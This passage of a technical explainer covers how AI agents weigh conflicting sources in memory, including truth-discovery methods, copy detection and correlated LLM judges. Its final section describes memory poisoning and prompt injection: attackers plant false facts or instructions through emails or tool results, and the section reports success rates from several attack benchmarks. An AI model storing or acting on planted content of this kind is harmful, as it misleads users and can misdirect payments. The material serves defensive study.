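The comparison is from 2014, but *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) repeats the conclusion that no estimator is best for every mix of sources. Majority vote is therefore the baseline for an agent's memory, and a developer has to test any replacement against it on the kinds of conflicts the agent meets.

### Applying the idea to language models

Classical truth discovery starts from a table of claims, but a language model usually has only documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search picks the documents most similar to a question, and the model answers from them. Similarity doesn't measure reliability, so a source can get false text retrieved by making it closely match the question.

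Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, combine retrieval with Li and Yu's weighted voting in a system called RA-RAG. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates how reliable each source is:

1. It turns claims in the documents into test questions. A document claiming that 5G networks cause COVID-19 leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?"
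2. It searches each source separately, and a language model answers each question from that source alone, or answers "I don't know".
3. A filter checks each answer against the retrieved documents and changes it to "I don't know" if they don't support it. Another model then groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The system alternates between a weighted vote on the answers and new reliability estimates, as in the five-source example. It leaves out "I don't know" when it calculates a source's agreement rate.

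The weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, used in place of the number of possible answers. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have answered, and takes a weighted vote among those four.

One test question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which was correct. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two sources that gave 2018, and 0.89 for the one that gave 2017. With six sources, these become weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct answer outweighs the wrong one by 4.34 to 1.48.

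The filter deals with a problem that classical methods didn't have. When a source has nothing relevant, a language model may answer from its training instead, and the source then gets credit for information it didn't contain. On one set of trivia questions, a small Llama model answered correctly 26% of the time when given irrelevant documents, and the filter cut this to 4%. In a test with one reliable source and four unreliable ones that rarely had relevant documents, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

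#### Tests with simulated sources

The researchers built artificial sources from true and false documents, with two patterns of reliability. In one, they drew each source's reliability from a beta distribution with an average of 0.6, so sources ranged smoothly from bad to good. In the other, which they call "adversary-hammer", each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. Every source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability, and the researchers tested it on 1,400 others.

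RA-RAG consistently beat the majority vote in the first pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the second pattern, with nine sources and questions that people had typed into Google. The last column gives the results of a weighted vote that uses the sources' true reliabilities.

| Unreliable sources | Standard retrieval | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Known reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
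| 1 of 9 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

With one unreliable source, estimating reliability did not help. With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG scored 23 points higher than majority voting and matched the system given the true reliabilities. The remaining errors came largely from missing information. Each of the two reliable sources lacked relevant documents for 40% of the questions, so for 16% of the questions neither source had any.

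A method based on agreement can succeed even when seven of nine sources are mostly false, provided the false sources seldom agree with one another. In this test, the researchers prepared nine wrong answers for each question, and each unreliable source picked one at random. The unreliable sources therefore seldom agreed, while the two reliable ones often did. Seven sources that all repeated the same lie would probably have won, as C, D and E did when they made the same mistakes.

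#### A test with real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They used claims by the politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged, and they checked the account's posts themselves. Their system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and compared the source's position with what it found on Google News.

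| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% |

The estimates put the three in the right order and were all within eight points. The test was favourable, though, because news sites cover politicians' claims heavily and some of the articles may have reported PolitiFact's own verdicts. The system judged individual claims correctly about 94% of the time for the politicians and 80% for the account, whose posts were recent and had less coverage. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised topics to be harder because few sources discuss them. Harlow's bank account is an extreme case, since hardly anyone outside the two companies has a reason to mention it.

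### Using a few known answers

An agent can sometimes find out the truth. For example, if the assistant phones a supplier to confirm a change of bank, it can then score every source that made a claim about the change.

A few confirmed answers can help more than a clever algorithm. Berti-Equille had 13 agents built on five language models answer multiple-choice questions. Classical methods sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because agents that share a model tend to share its mistakes. But when she used the correct answers to 20 questions to choose the most accurate agent, that agent alone beat every voting method she tried on three benchmarks. Her agents all faced the same questions, but an invoice assistant's sources rarely do, so checking them all might take many more than 20 phone calls. She also treats her method's reliability scores only as a ranking. A score of 0.9 from such a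 method doesn't justify a likelihood ratio of 9, though a record of confirmed answers comes closer to justifying one.

A system without confirmed answers can still choose more carefully what to use as an answer key. *CauTion* (2026) combines a language model with several algorithms that infer which variables in a data set cause which others. It tests the language model on the cases where the algorithms agree, and scores each algorithm by its agreement with the others. Grading each source against a key built only from other sources removes a bias in the five-source example, where C, D and E outvoted the others on question 5 and the first round then counted that answer in their favour.

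Other recent systems don't estimate the reliability of individual sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a fixed reliability and multiplies a document's similarity score by it. In a test on 120 health documents, the search returned fewer misleading documents with this method. *CoVer* (2026), a system for checking claims, looks for consensus among the pieces of evidence and doesn't consider their sources' credibility. A fixed rating works from a source's first message, but it would give every email from outside the company the same score, whether Harlow or a thief had sent it.

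### Deciding one write at a time

The five-source procedure corrected question 5 only because it had the sources' answers to the other four questions. A live memory seldom has that advantage. When the September email arrives, the assistant must decide what to store without the claims that will come in October. Jlassi and colleagues say they did not use truth discovery in a shared memory for this reason, because the methods compute over a whole collection, while the memory has to settle each write as it comes.

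An obvious compromise is to keep a running score for each source and update it after every decision. The five-source example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the questions arrive one at a time, and the system estimates each source's reliability like this:

w = (agreements so far + 1) / (questions so far + 2)

The weight is still 2w − 1, and a plain majority decides the first question. If the questions arrive in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, the system gets all five right. By the time it reaches question 5, A and B each have a weight of 2/3 and the other three have 0.

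If the system processes the same answers with question 5 first, followed by 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gets every question wrong. C, D and E win the first vote, so their weights rise to 1/3, while those of A and B fall to −1/3. On question 1, "no" then beats "yes" by 2/3 to −1/3, even though three of the five sources answered "yes". A and B are counted as wrong again, and their weights keep falling until the end.

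The damage comes from treating the system's own earlier decisions as the truth. Jlassi and colleagues avoid this by changing a source's trust score only when someone outside the system has established which claim was right. They also show that reliability estimates made in advance can help with live decisions. On their synthetic benchmark, the system decided 58% of conflicts when it used scores calculated from separate training data, and 69% of those decisions were right. When every source had the same neutral score, it decided only 33% of conflicts, and 63% of those decisions were right.

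Another remedy is to rerun the full procedure at intervals. Li and colleagues note that most truth discovery methods must start over when new data arrive, though researchers have designed some for continuous streams. Starting over can be fast. With 1,000 sources, RA-RAG took almost 15 hours on one graphics processor to estimate reliability, but the model spent nearly all of that time reading documents and answering questions. The repeated voting took less than 0.2 seconds. A memory that already stores claims in labelled fields could skip most of the reading and recalculate every night.

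The assistant could then use last night's reliability estimates for today's messages, and the nightly run could revise decisions that later claims have cast doubt on. In the bad ordering above, a full run after the fifth question would recover all five answers. This requires a memory that keeps rejected claims and their sources, because the method learns from disagreements, which last-write-wins deletes. A nightly correction comes too late for payments the assistant has already made, so the assistant should not act on an uncertain claim about a bank account until someone has confirmed it.

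Updating reliability estimates more often wouldn't solve every problem. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source can suddenly start to spread falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account. If a thief takes over Harlow's mailbox, the estimate of Harlow's reliability will be based on months of honest invoices, so it will be at its highest when the false account number arrives.

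## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Truth discovery methods treat agreement between sources as a sign that a claim is true. This only makes sense if the sources could have disagreed. The purchasing agent in the invoice example could not have disagreed, because it copied Harlow's new account number from the September email.

### Independence given the truth

Agreement is strong evidence when sources are *independent given the truth*, which means that

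P(both reports | true answer) = P(first report | true answer) × P(second report | true answer)

The condition "given the truth" matters because accurate sources often agree without any contact. Two clerks who look up a number separately will usually both find the right one.

Copying can be partial. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, where sources are right 90% of the time, a second independent report of 9023 raised the probability of a change from 8% to 45%. Suppose instead that the second source copies the first 80% of the time and looks up the number independently the other 20%. It then also reports 9023 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if 9023 is correct, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.82, about 1.2 instead of 9, so the probability rises only to about 10%.

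### Different names, same mistakes

Sources with different names, even from different companies, can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. They measured the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. They then converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

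effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their ρ was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

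Each additional judge of the same kind helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.21, that limit is just under five. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise proves that random variation in the share of correct votes never disappears, however many agents vote, as long as the correlation stays above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

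A few accurate judges who share their rare mistakes can beat a more varied panel, so the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Hossain and colleagues' most independent panel, a mix of 11 strong and weak judges, had an effective number of 3.8, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time on the main test. The three strong models alone reached 93.3%.

Agents also lose independence when they talk to each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered questions and then either debated for twelve rounds or reconsidered alone. After debating, the three were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone. A system that needs independent opinions from its agents therefore has to record them before the agents talk.

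### Three copies against two accurate sources

In the earlier five-source example, C, D and E made different mistakes, and weighting sources by reliability corrected the majority's error. Suppose instead that C, D and E are copies of one another, and that the true answer is still always yes.

| Source | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
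| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |

The majority follows the copies and gets questions 4 and 5 wrong. Each source's weight is again 2w − 1, where w is now the share of its answers that match the majority. C, D and E match on all five questions, so each gets the full weight of 1. A and B match on three of the five, so each has a w of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2. On the next vote, reliability weighting increases the wrong answer's margin, and "no" wins questions 4 and 5 by 3 to 0.4 instead of 3 to 2.

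If C, D and E share a single vote, "yes" wins both questions by 2 to 1. A and B then agree with every answer and get a weight of 1, and the shared vote gets 0.2. This correction depends on knowing who copied whom, which an agent can look up if it has good lineage records and otherwise has to infer from the answers.

### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) defines two sources as dependent if they derive the same part of their data, directly or through others, from a common source. It detects dependence by looking for shared errors. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the true answer but seldom on the same false one. A related paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009), compares this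 to a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying because they chose the same wrong answers in a multiple-choice quiz.

The method multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent by one factor for each question they both answer. Here ε is the probability that an independent answer is wrong, n is the number of possible wrong answers, and c is the share of answers that a copier copies. The last column uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings from the method's test on bookstores.

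| What the two sources give | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | c / (1 − ε) + 1 − c | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | cn / ε + 1 − c | about 400 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

Suppose two supplier directories list the same eight firms. They agree on six account numbers, all correct, and differ on two. The starting probability that one directory copies from the other is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each shared correct number multiplies those odds by 1.2, and each difference multiplies them by 0.2. The odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 0.2², which is a probability of about 3%. A shared wrong number multiplies the odds by 400 instead of 1.2, so if one of the six shared numbers is wrong, the probability rises to 91%.

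A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives a factor of only 4.2. A shared error is also weaker evidence between poor sources, because they err often. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) calculates a factor of about 49 for a false value shared by two sources that are each right 20% of the time, with 50 possible wrong values. Li and colleagues point out that the method has little evidence to use when sources copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes.

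#### Discounting the copied votes

A copier may still check some answers itself, so Dong and colleagues discount its vote instead of discarding it. They count the sources behind a value one at a time:

vote of a source = product, over the sources already counted, of (1 − c × probability of dependence)

If three sources give the same value and each pair is dependent with probability 0.4, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14. If all three are certainly dependent, their votes are 1, 0.2 and 0.04, for a total of 1.24.

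The method uses false answers to calculate which sources are dependent, but it needs the result of that calculation to choose which answers are true. It therefore alternates between the two steps until the answers stop changing. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy.

The researchers tested these methods on book listings from 877 online shops. They compared the author lists each method chose with the covers of 100 books, and counted a missing name or a wrong order as an error. A plain vote got 71% of the lists right. Weighting sources by accuracy alone got 79%, discounting copies alone got 83%, and doing both got 87%. In simulations where four fifths of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without checking for copies did worse than a plain vote, as it does in the example with C, D and E.

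Being copied often was no sign of quality. A vote among only the ten shops that seemed to have the most copiers got 58% right.

Sources that deliberately spread falsehoods can avoid detection by copying less. In a simulation with 25 other sources, even 1,000 falsifiers did not change any answers when they copied everything from one source. Six were enough to change an answer when each copied half of its answers and picked the rest at random.

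### When the copies are in the majority

Detecting copying by shared mistakes can fail when the copies win the vote, because their mistakes then count as the truth. If the vote makes "no" the answer to questions 4 and 5 in the example, C, D and E seem to share five true answers and no false ones, while A and B seem to share two false ones. With the factors for yes-or-no questions, the calculated probability of copying is 38% for each pair of actual copies and 88% for A and B, so the method would discount the two accurate sources.

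Dong and colleagues foresaw this danger. In the first round, their method allows for each answer being true or false, so it starts from how much the sources agree rather than from the majority's answers. This precaution works in their example, where three of the five sources also form a copying group. The other two sources disagree with each other on two questions, so the method discounts them slightly less than the copies, and the right answer to one disputed question wins by 1.30 to 1.24.

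The precaution fails for A and B because they agree on everything, just as C, D and E do. Even if the method treats every matching pair as certain to be copying, "no" wins by 1.24 to 1.20, and the method takes "no" as the truth in the next round. The answers alone can't distinguish two sources that are always right from two that copy each other, so the method needs a record of where each source got its answers.

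### Discounting agents built on the same model

Berti-Equille designed a method called BP-TD for agents that share mistakes because they run on the same language model. It gives each agent a weight w that depends on the size of its group, and she compares three ways of finding the groups:

- *By base model.* If k agents run on the same model, each gets a weight of 1/k. This requires provenance but no answers.
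- *By agreement.* An agent that agrees closely with k − 1 others gets a weight of 1/k, whether or not the answers they share are right.
- *By shared mistakes.* This adapts Dong and colleagues' idea and uses the method's current estimate of the truth to decide what counts as a mistake.

She tested them by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers to school science questions. Once these agents were the majority, grouping by shared mistakes scored about 46%, because its estimate of the correct answers now matched the false ones. Grouping by base model kept the score at about 86%. When the false agents hid their common origin, grouping by agreement still scored about 72%.

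#### How the method updates its estimates

BP-TD extends the Dawid–Skene model in a simplified form, with one reliability r for each agent instead of a table of error rates. For every question, it calculates a belief b in each possible answer v:

log b(v) = constant + sum, over the agents, of w × s

s = average of log r, if the agent chose v

s = average of log(1 − r) − log(number of possible answers − 1), if it chose another answer

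The averages allow for uncertainty about r. The method then updates each agent's reliability from its beliefs in the answers that the agent gave:

α = α₀ + sum of b(agent's answer) over the questions

β = β₀ + sum of (1 − b(agent's answer)) over the questions

estimated reliability = α / (α + β)

Every agent starts with the same values, α₀ and β₀. From there, α works like a count of right answers and β like a count of wrong ones. An answer to which the method assigns a 70% probability of being right adds 0.7 to α and 0.3 to β.

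Multiplying the logarithm of a likelihood ratio by w raises the ratio to the power w. Suppose three copies each have a likelihood ratio of 9. Without weights, they multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. With a weight of 1/3, each contributes the cube root of 9, so together they multiply the odds by 9, the same as one source.

#### What discounting gained

Berti-Equille tested BP-TD on the 13 agents described earlier, with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The largest group, six agents using Llama 3.2, was also the weakest, with 43% to 49% of answers right. Four agents used Qwen 2.5 and got 76% to 83% right. Three other models had one agent each.

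With agents grouped by base model, BP-TD scored 71.6% on 160 questions, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote. On 10,000 questions, BP-TD scored 70.7% and the majority vote 67.4%. BP-TD was not given the correct answers in either test. Three other methods scored below the majority vote on the 160 questions: Dong and colleagues' method for discounting copies (57.0%), their version that also estimates accuracy (53.0%), and Dawid–Skene (50.0%). Dawid–Skene's answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents 98.8% of the time, and that answer was right only 47% of the time.

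Dawid–Skene also tended to rank better agents below worse ones. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.62 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 an exact reversal. BP-TD, with agents grouped by agreement, reached 0.94. Shared errors caused Dawid–Skene's poor result, since it beat the majority vote by 99.2% to 97.8% on simulated agents with independent errors.

Almost all of BP-TD's gain in accuracy came from the weights. Its first round is a weighted vote. With fixed settings, later rounds changed the score by at most 1.3 points on any of the four benchmarks. Without the weights, repeating the updates lowered the score from 62.4% to 51.3%, because each round gave more credit to the Llama group.

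#### When discounting hurts

Counting a group once is a mistake if the group is usually right and the agents outside it are worse. Berti-Equille repeated the test on hundreds of smaller selections of agents. In random selections where the largest group wasn't the most accurate, discounting beat the majority vote on MMLU 98% of the time, typically by ten points. Where the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost 84% of the time, typically by three points. She also added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full set. The majority vote's accuracy rose to 80.8%, while BP-TD's stayed at 71% to 72% because it treated the copies as one group.

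To tell these cases apart without correct answers, she tried measuring how often the largest group agreed with everyone else and how often discounting changed the majority's answer. Across 2,852 selections from four benchmarks, neither measure was much better than a coin toss at predicting whether discounting would help.

A few questions with known answers are more useful. As the previous section described, using 20 labelled questions to choose the best agent beat every voting method on three benchmarks. On MMLU, that agent scored 80.5% and BP-TD scored 71.1%, and even five labelled questions were enough to pick an agent that scored higher. With fewer than about 40 labels, using them to adjust BP-TD's grouping threshold worked worse than keeping the default. Hossain and colleagues also use a small labelled set, but to choose a voting rule. On eight sets of fact-checking questions, their method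 chose a plain majority vote every time.

The invoice assistant can avoid double counting by grouping sources by lineage, but it can't determine from the grouping which group to believe. If five company departments copied a supplier's number from a carefully checked register, they should count as one source, though that source may deserve a lot of weight.

### Copies in a shared memory

When several agents write to one memory, copies arise in ordinary use because an agent reads a stored claim, restates it and saves it again. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a false majority. Its system, CAMA, groups the memories it retrieves by underlying evidence and averages the support within each group instead of adding it up, so ten restatements of one email count no more than one. If too few independent groups remain, the system searches again in different words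 or follows a memory back to its recorded parent. In the Harlow case, following the memories back would show that the purchasing agent's message and the entry "Paid Harlow at 9023" both lead to the September email.

Stopping false claims before they enter the memory is harder. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, published in September 2026, introduced the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test rules for this. Each scenario runs for six rounds with a team of six agents. The agents receive invented source documents, read the shared memory and propose claims. A rule then admits each claim, requires more evidence, keeps the claim private or abstains. Only admitted claims enter the memory. At the end, another agent answers a question using only that memory. The researchers decide in advance which documents are copies, and they log every read and write.

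Each of four models was tested on 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of false claims admitted, then the percentage of true claims admitted.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Language model as judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
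| Two independent sources | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Authoritative type of source | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

The majority vote and the judge admitted true and false claims at similar rates. The rule requiring two independent sources admitted a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones, partly because 20 of the 100 scenarios contained a reworded copy of a false claim and only ten contained an independent restatement of a true one. The last rule admits recent claims from authoritative documents, such as official registers, if nothing contradicts them. It kept out most false claims with every model. With Llama it also admitted only 13% of true claims, yet the final agent gave the true answer in 65% of the scenarios that had one. This was possible because the agents often proposed the same claim many times, and it had to be admitted only once.

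#### What perfect records of copying can't fix

In some scenarios, an agent receives a claim and a second document that repeats it, which may be a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy or an independent restatement. The table shows how often each of three rules admitted the claim, again with false claims first and true claims second.

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
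| Two independent sources, judged by wording | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Two independent sources, with the true lineage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |
| Authoritative type of source | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |

Rewording a copy was enough to make it pass as a second source. Giving the rule the true lineage fixed this, but the rule still admitted false claims that two sources had made independently. It also rejected every true claim that had only one real source. Under the authoritative-source rule, when the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, the final agent adopted the claim 70% of the time. Each figure comes from 20 or 40 scenarios, so small differences mean little.

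When the memory contained a false claim and nothing to contradict it, the final agent stated the claim as fact in 97% to 99% of the tests, depending on the model. The instructions made this likely by requiring the agent to rely only on the shared memory and describing its contents as vetted. When the memory contained one true claim alongside the false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests. Invoice systems work under similar conditions if they pass only a stored number to the payment step.

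Agents produced a lot of agreement by restating what they had read, but hardly any new falsehoods. With Claude Opus 5 and no filter on what entered the memory, stopping the agents from reading the memory cut their proposals from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario. The number of false claims written only fell from 28 to 27 over 60 scenarios. The researchers didn't test whether the extra agreement would help false claims pass a rule that counts supporters.

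#### Sending doubtful agreement to review

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a more cautious approach to lessons that agents draw from records of their own work. Its system, GovMem, treats observations as related if they share a prompt, a tool, some context or an earlier event. It estimates how much independent support a proposed memory has, looks for evidence against it, and checks where it applies. It then accepts the memory, rejects it or sends it to a person.

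On artificial data, 59.7% of the memories accepted by counting repetitions were false, compared with 4.0% for GovMem. On 120 proposed memories from the researchers' own projects, a rule that counts distinct sources and checks scope had a false share of 37.1%, compared with 3.2% for GovMem. But GovMem sent 69% of the proposals to a person and accepted only 45% of the good ones automatically. A much simpler rule, which sends every proposal with related evidence to review, had almost the same false share, 3.3%, while accepting 88% of the good proposals and sending 49% of all proposals to review.

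The results were worse on records from other people's coding agents. Reviewers examined 133 difficult proposals, including 72 that an earlier version of the system had accepted, and found none safe to store automatically. Many cited standard output from testing software as proof, although the tests were unrelated to the claim, a problem that tracking dependence doesn't solve.

### The argument from numbers

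The reasoning "many sources say so, therefore believe it" depends on several premises:

1. Several sources assert the claim.
2. Each source is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.
3. Given the truth, the sources' reports are independent.
4. Together, the reports outweigh the evidence against the claim, including how unlikely it was beforehand.
5. Therefore, the claim is probably true.

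Three sources give 9023 as Harlow's new account: the email, the website and the purchasing agent.

Sources can agree often without meeting the requirement that each one tends toward the truth. Berti-Equille's agents agreed about as often on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, as on MMLU, but discounting groups helped only on MMLU. The amount of agreement therefore couldn't show whether the shared answers were right.

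Whether the email and the website are independent depends on what may have gone wrong. A thief who can send email but can't edit Harlow's website couldn't put 9023 on both, so the website is a separate check against that threat. A confused bookkeeper could have put the staff account in both places. Using the earlier figures, the probability of a change is 45% if the two are independent and 8% if the same person supplied both numbers. The purchasing agent's message adds no evidence in either case.

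The three sources for 4417 are also weaker than they look. The contract dates from January, the assistant's notes repeat it, and the user remembers payments that the assistant made from those notes. All three would still give 4417 if Harlow had changed banks in September, so they are no evidence against a recent change. The main reason to keep 4417 is that suppliers rarely change banks.

The assistant's six sources therefore amount to one or two pieces of evidence about the change, and even if they count as two, the change is less likely than not to be genuine. A call to the phone number in the January contract would provide new evidence, preferably from someone other than the bookkeeper.

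## Memory poisoning: false beliefs planted by an attacker

*Memory poisoning* means causing an agent to store false or harmful content that affects later sessions. If a thief wrote the September email and the assistant saves 9023 as Harlow's account, the thief has poisoned its memory. The thief doesn't need access to the assistant or its memory store, only a way to send the assistant something it will read.

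An honest mistake can leave the same false entry in memory as an attack, but an attacker chooses which fact to falsify and when. For example, a thief might falsify a bank account number in a message that looks routine. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, note that most truth discovery methods treat unreliable values as random mistakes by well-meaning sources, so a planted lie violates their main assumption.

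In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes a security specialist who says that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas an agent may recall a planted memory weeks later. Attackers often plant memories by injecting an instruction to save them.

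Memory poisoning affects only the agents that share the poisoned store, whereas poisoning a model's training data changes the model itself and can affect everyone who uses it.

### Planted facts and planted instructions

A planted memory can be a fact about the world, such as "Harlow's account ends in 9023", or an instruction that tells the agent what to do. Yang and colleagues open their paper on MemoryDojo with an email that falsely states that the user prefers invoices to be forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might forward every invoice from then on.

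The difference is in what the memory ends up containing, not how it got there. A hidden command can make an agent save a factual claim, and an agent may also save a false claim from a document that contains no command. Kwon found that a memory system can turn a planted rumour into a firm statement, so the false claim need not sound certain when it is planted.

Planted facts are harder to recognise than planted commands. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best caught 84% of attacks with conspicuous patterns, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, records or procedures. A planted fact also doesn't require the agent to disobey anyone, because an assistant that pays 9023 is doing what its user asked, but with a wrong number.

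### The three stages of an attack

A planted memory has to pass three stages before it does any harm:

1. *Written.* The system stores the false content, in the attacker's words or its own.
2. *Retrieved.* The system brings the content back into the model's context in a later session.
3. *Acted on.* The model relies on it when it answers or uses a tool.

The thief's attack fails if the assistant never saves the new number, if the October search returns only the note about the contract, or if the model sees both numbers and asks the user which is right. The overall success rate is therefore a product:

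success rate = share written × share of those retrieved × share of those acted on

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each factor. They studied *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user that has no effect until a later conversation. In one test, the false memories were meant to trigger harmful actions by an agent running on GPT-5.4. When the later request was on a related topic, the three shares were 81%, 90% and 86%, for an overall rate of 63%. For unrelated requests, they were 79%, 14% and 27%, for an overall rate of 3%. The system stored the false memories about equally often in both cases, so the share written was a poor predictor of the harm that followed.

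MemoryDojo compares memory systems in the same way. It contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, with each task in its own session. In each run, the researchers plant an instruction once, in a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one of the four areas, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In each pair, the first figure is for the original planted text and the second is for a version the researchers optimised for that memory system.

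| Memory system | Runs in which it was written (%) | Later tasks in which it was retrieved (%) | Later tasks in which it was acted on (%) | Runs with at least one such task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 / 98 | 90 / 93 | 21 / 44 | 46 / 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 / 100 | 33 / 31 | 8 / 9 | 25 / 30 |
| Letta | 99 / 96 | 65 / 72 | 15 / 46 | 17 / 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 / 77 | 57 / 72 | 8 / 21 | 15 / 40 |
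| Memora | 98 / 99 | 86 / 93 | 20 / 30 | 39 / 67 |

Four of the systems stored the original instruction almost every time, yet the agent followed it in only 8% to 21% of later tasks. Optimisation raised that range to 9%–46%. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but when the instruction was present, the agent followed it in 64% of tasks, up from 24%.

The optimised attacks were sometimes less visible at first. With Mem0, the agent obeyed the original text in 21% of the sessions where it first read it, and the optimised text in 10%. Over later tasks, the rate rose from 8% to 21%. The optimised attack would have seemed weaker to someone who watched only the first session.

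MemoryDojo tests planted instructions, so its figures may not apply to a false account number. A model has more reason to question an instruction to forward invoices than an account number in a field where it expects one.

### How false content gets written

Dash and colleagues identify four *write channels*, or ways in which outside content can enter an agent's memory:

- *Explicit instruction.* The agent reads an instruction to save something and obeys it.
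- *Standing policy.* The agent's permanent instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and the model judges the false content to be relevant.
- *Compaction.* When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent summarises what has happened and includes the false content.
- *Learned procedure.* The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, with a step that the attacker supplied.

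Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that the agent wrote to memory. The second is the percentage of those attacks that changed its behaviour in a later session, so it measures retrieval and action together.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
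|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18 / 44 | 43 / 86 |
| Command that takes effect after an ordinary reply from the user | 68 / 14 | 76 / 93 |
| Claim repeated so that a summary will include it | 45 / 11 | 85 / 70 |
| Plausible false fact | 8 / 6 | 65 / 42 |
| False record of a past success | 32 / 12 | 73 / 35 |
| Harmful step in a learned procedure | not applicable | 58 / 62 |

On OpenClaw, the delayed commands got into memory almost four times as often as the direct ones. But multiplying the two figures gives similar overall success rates, 9% for delayed commands and 8% for direct ones.

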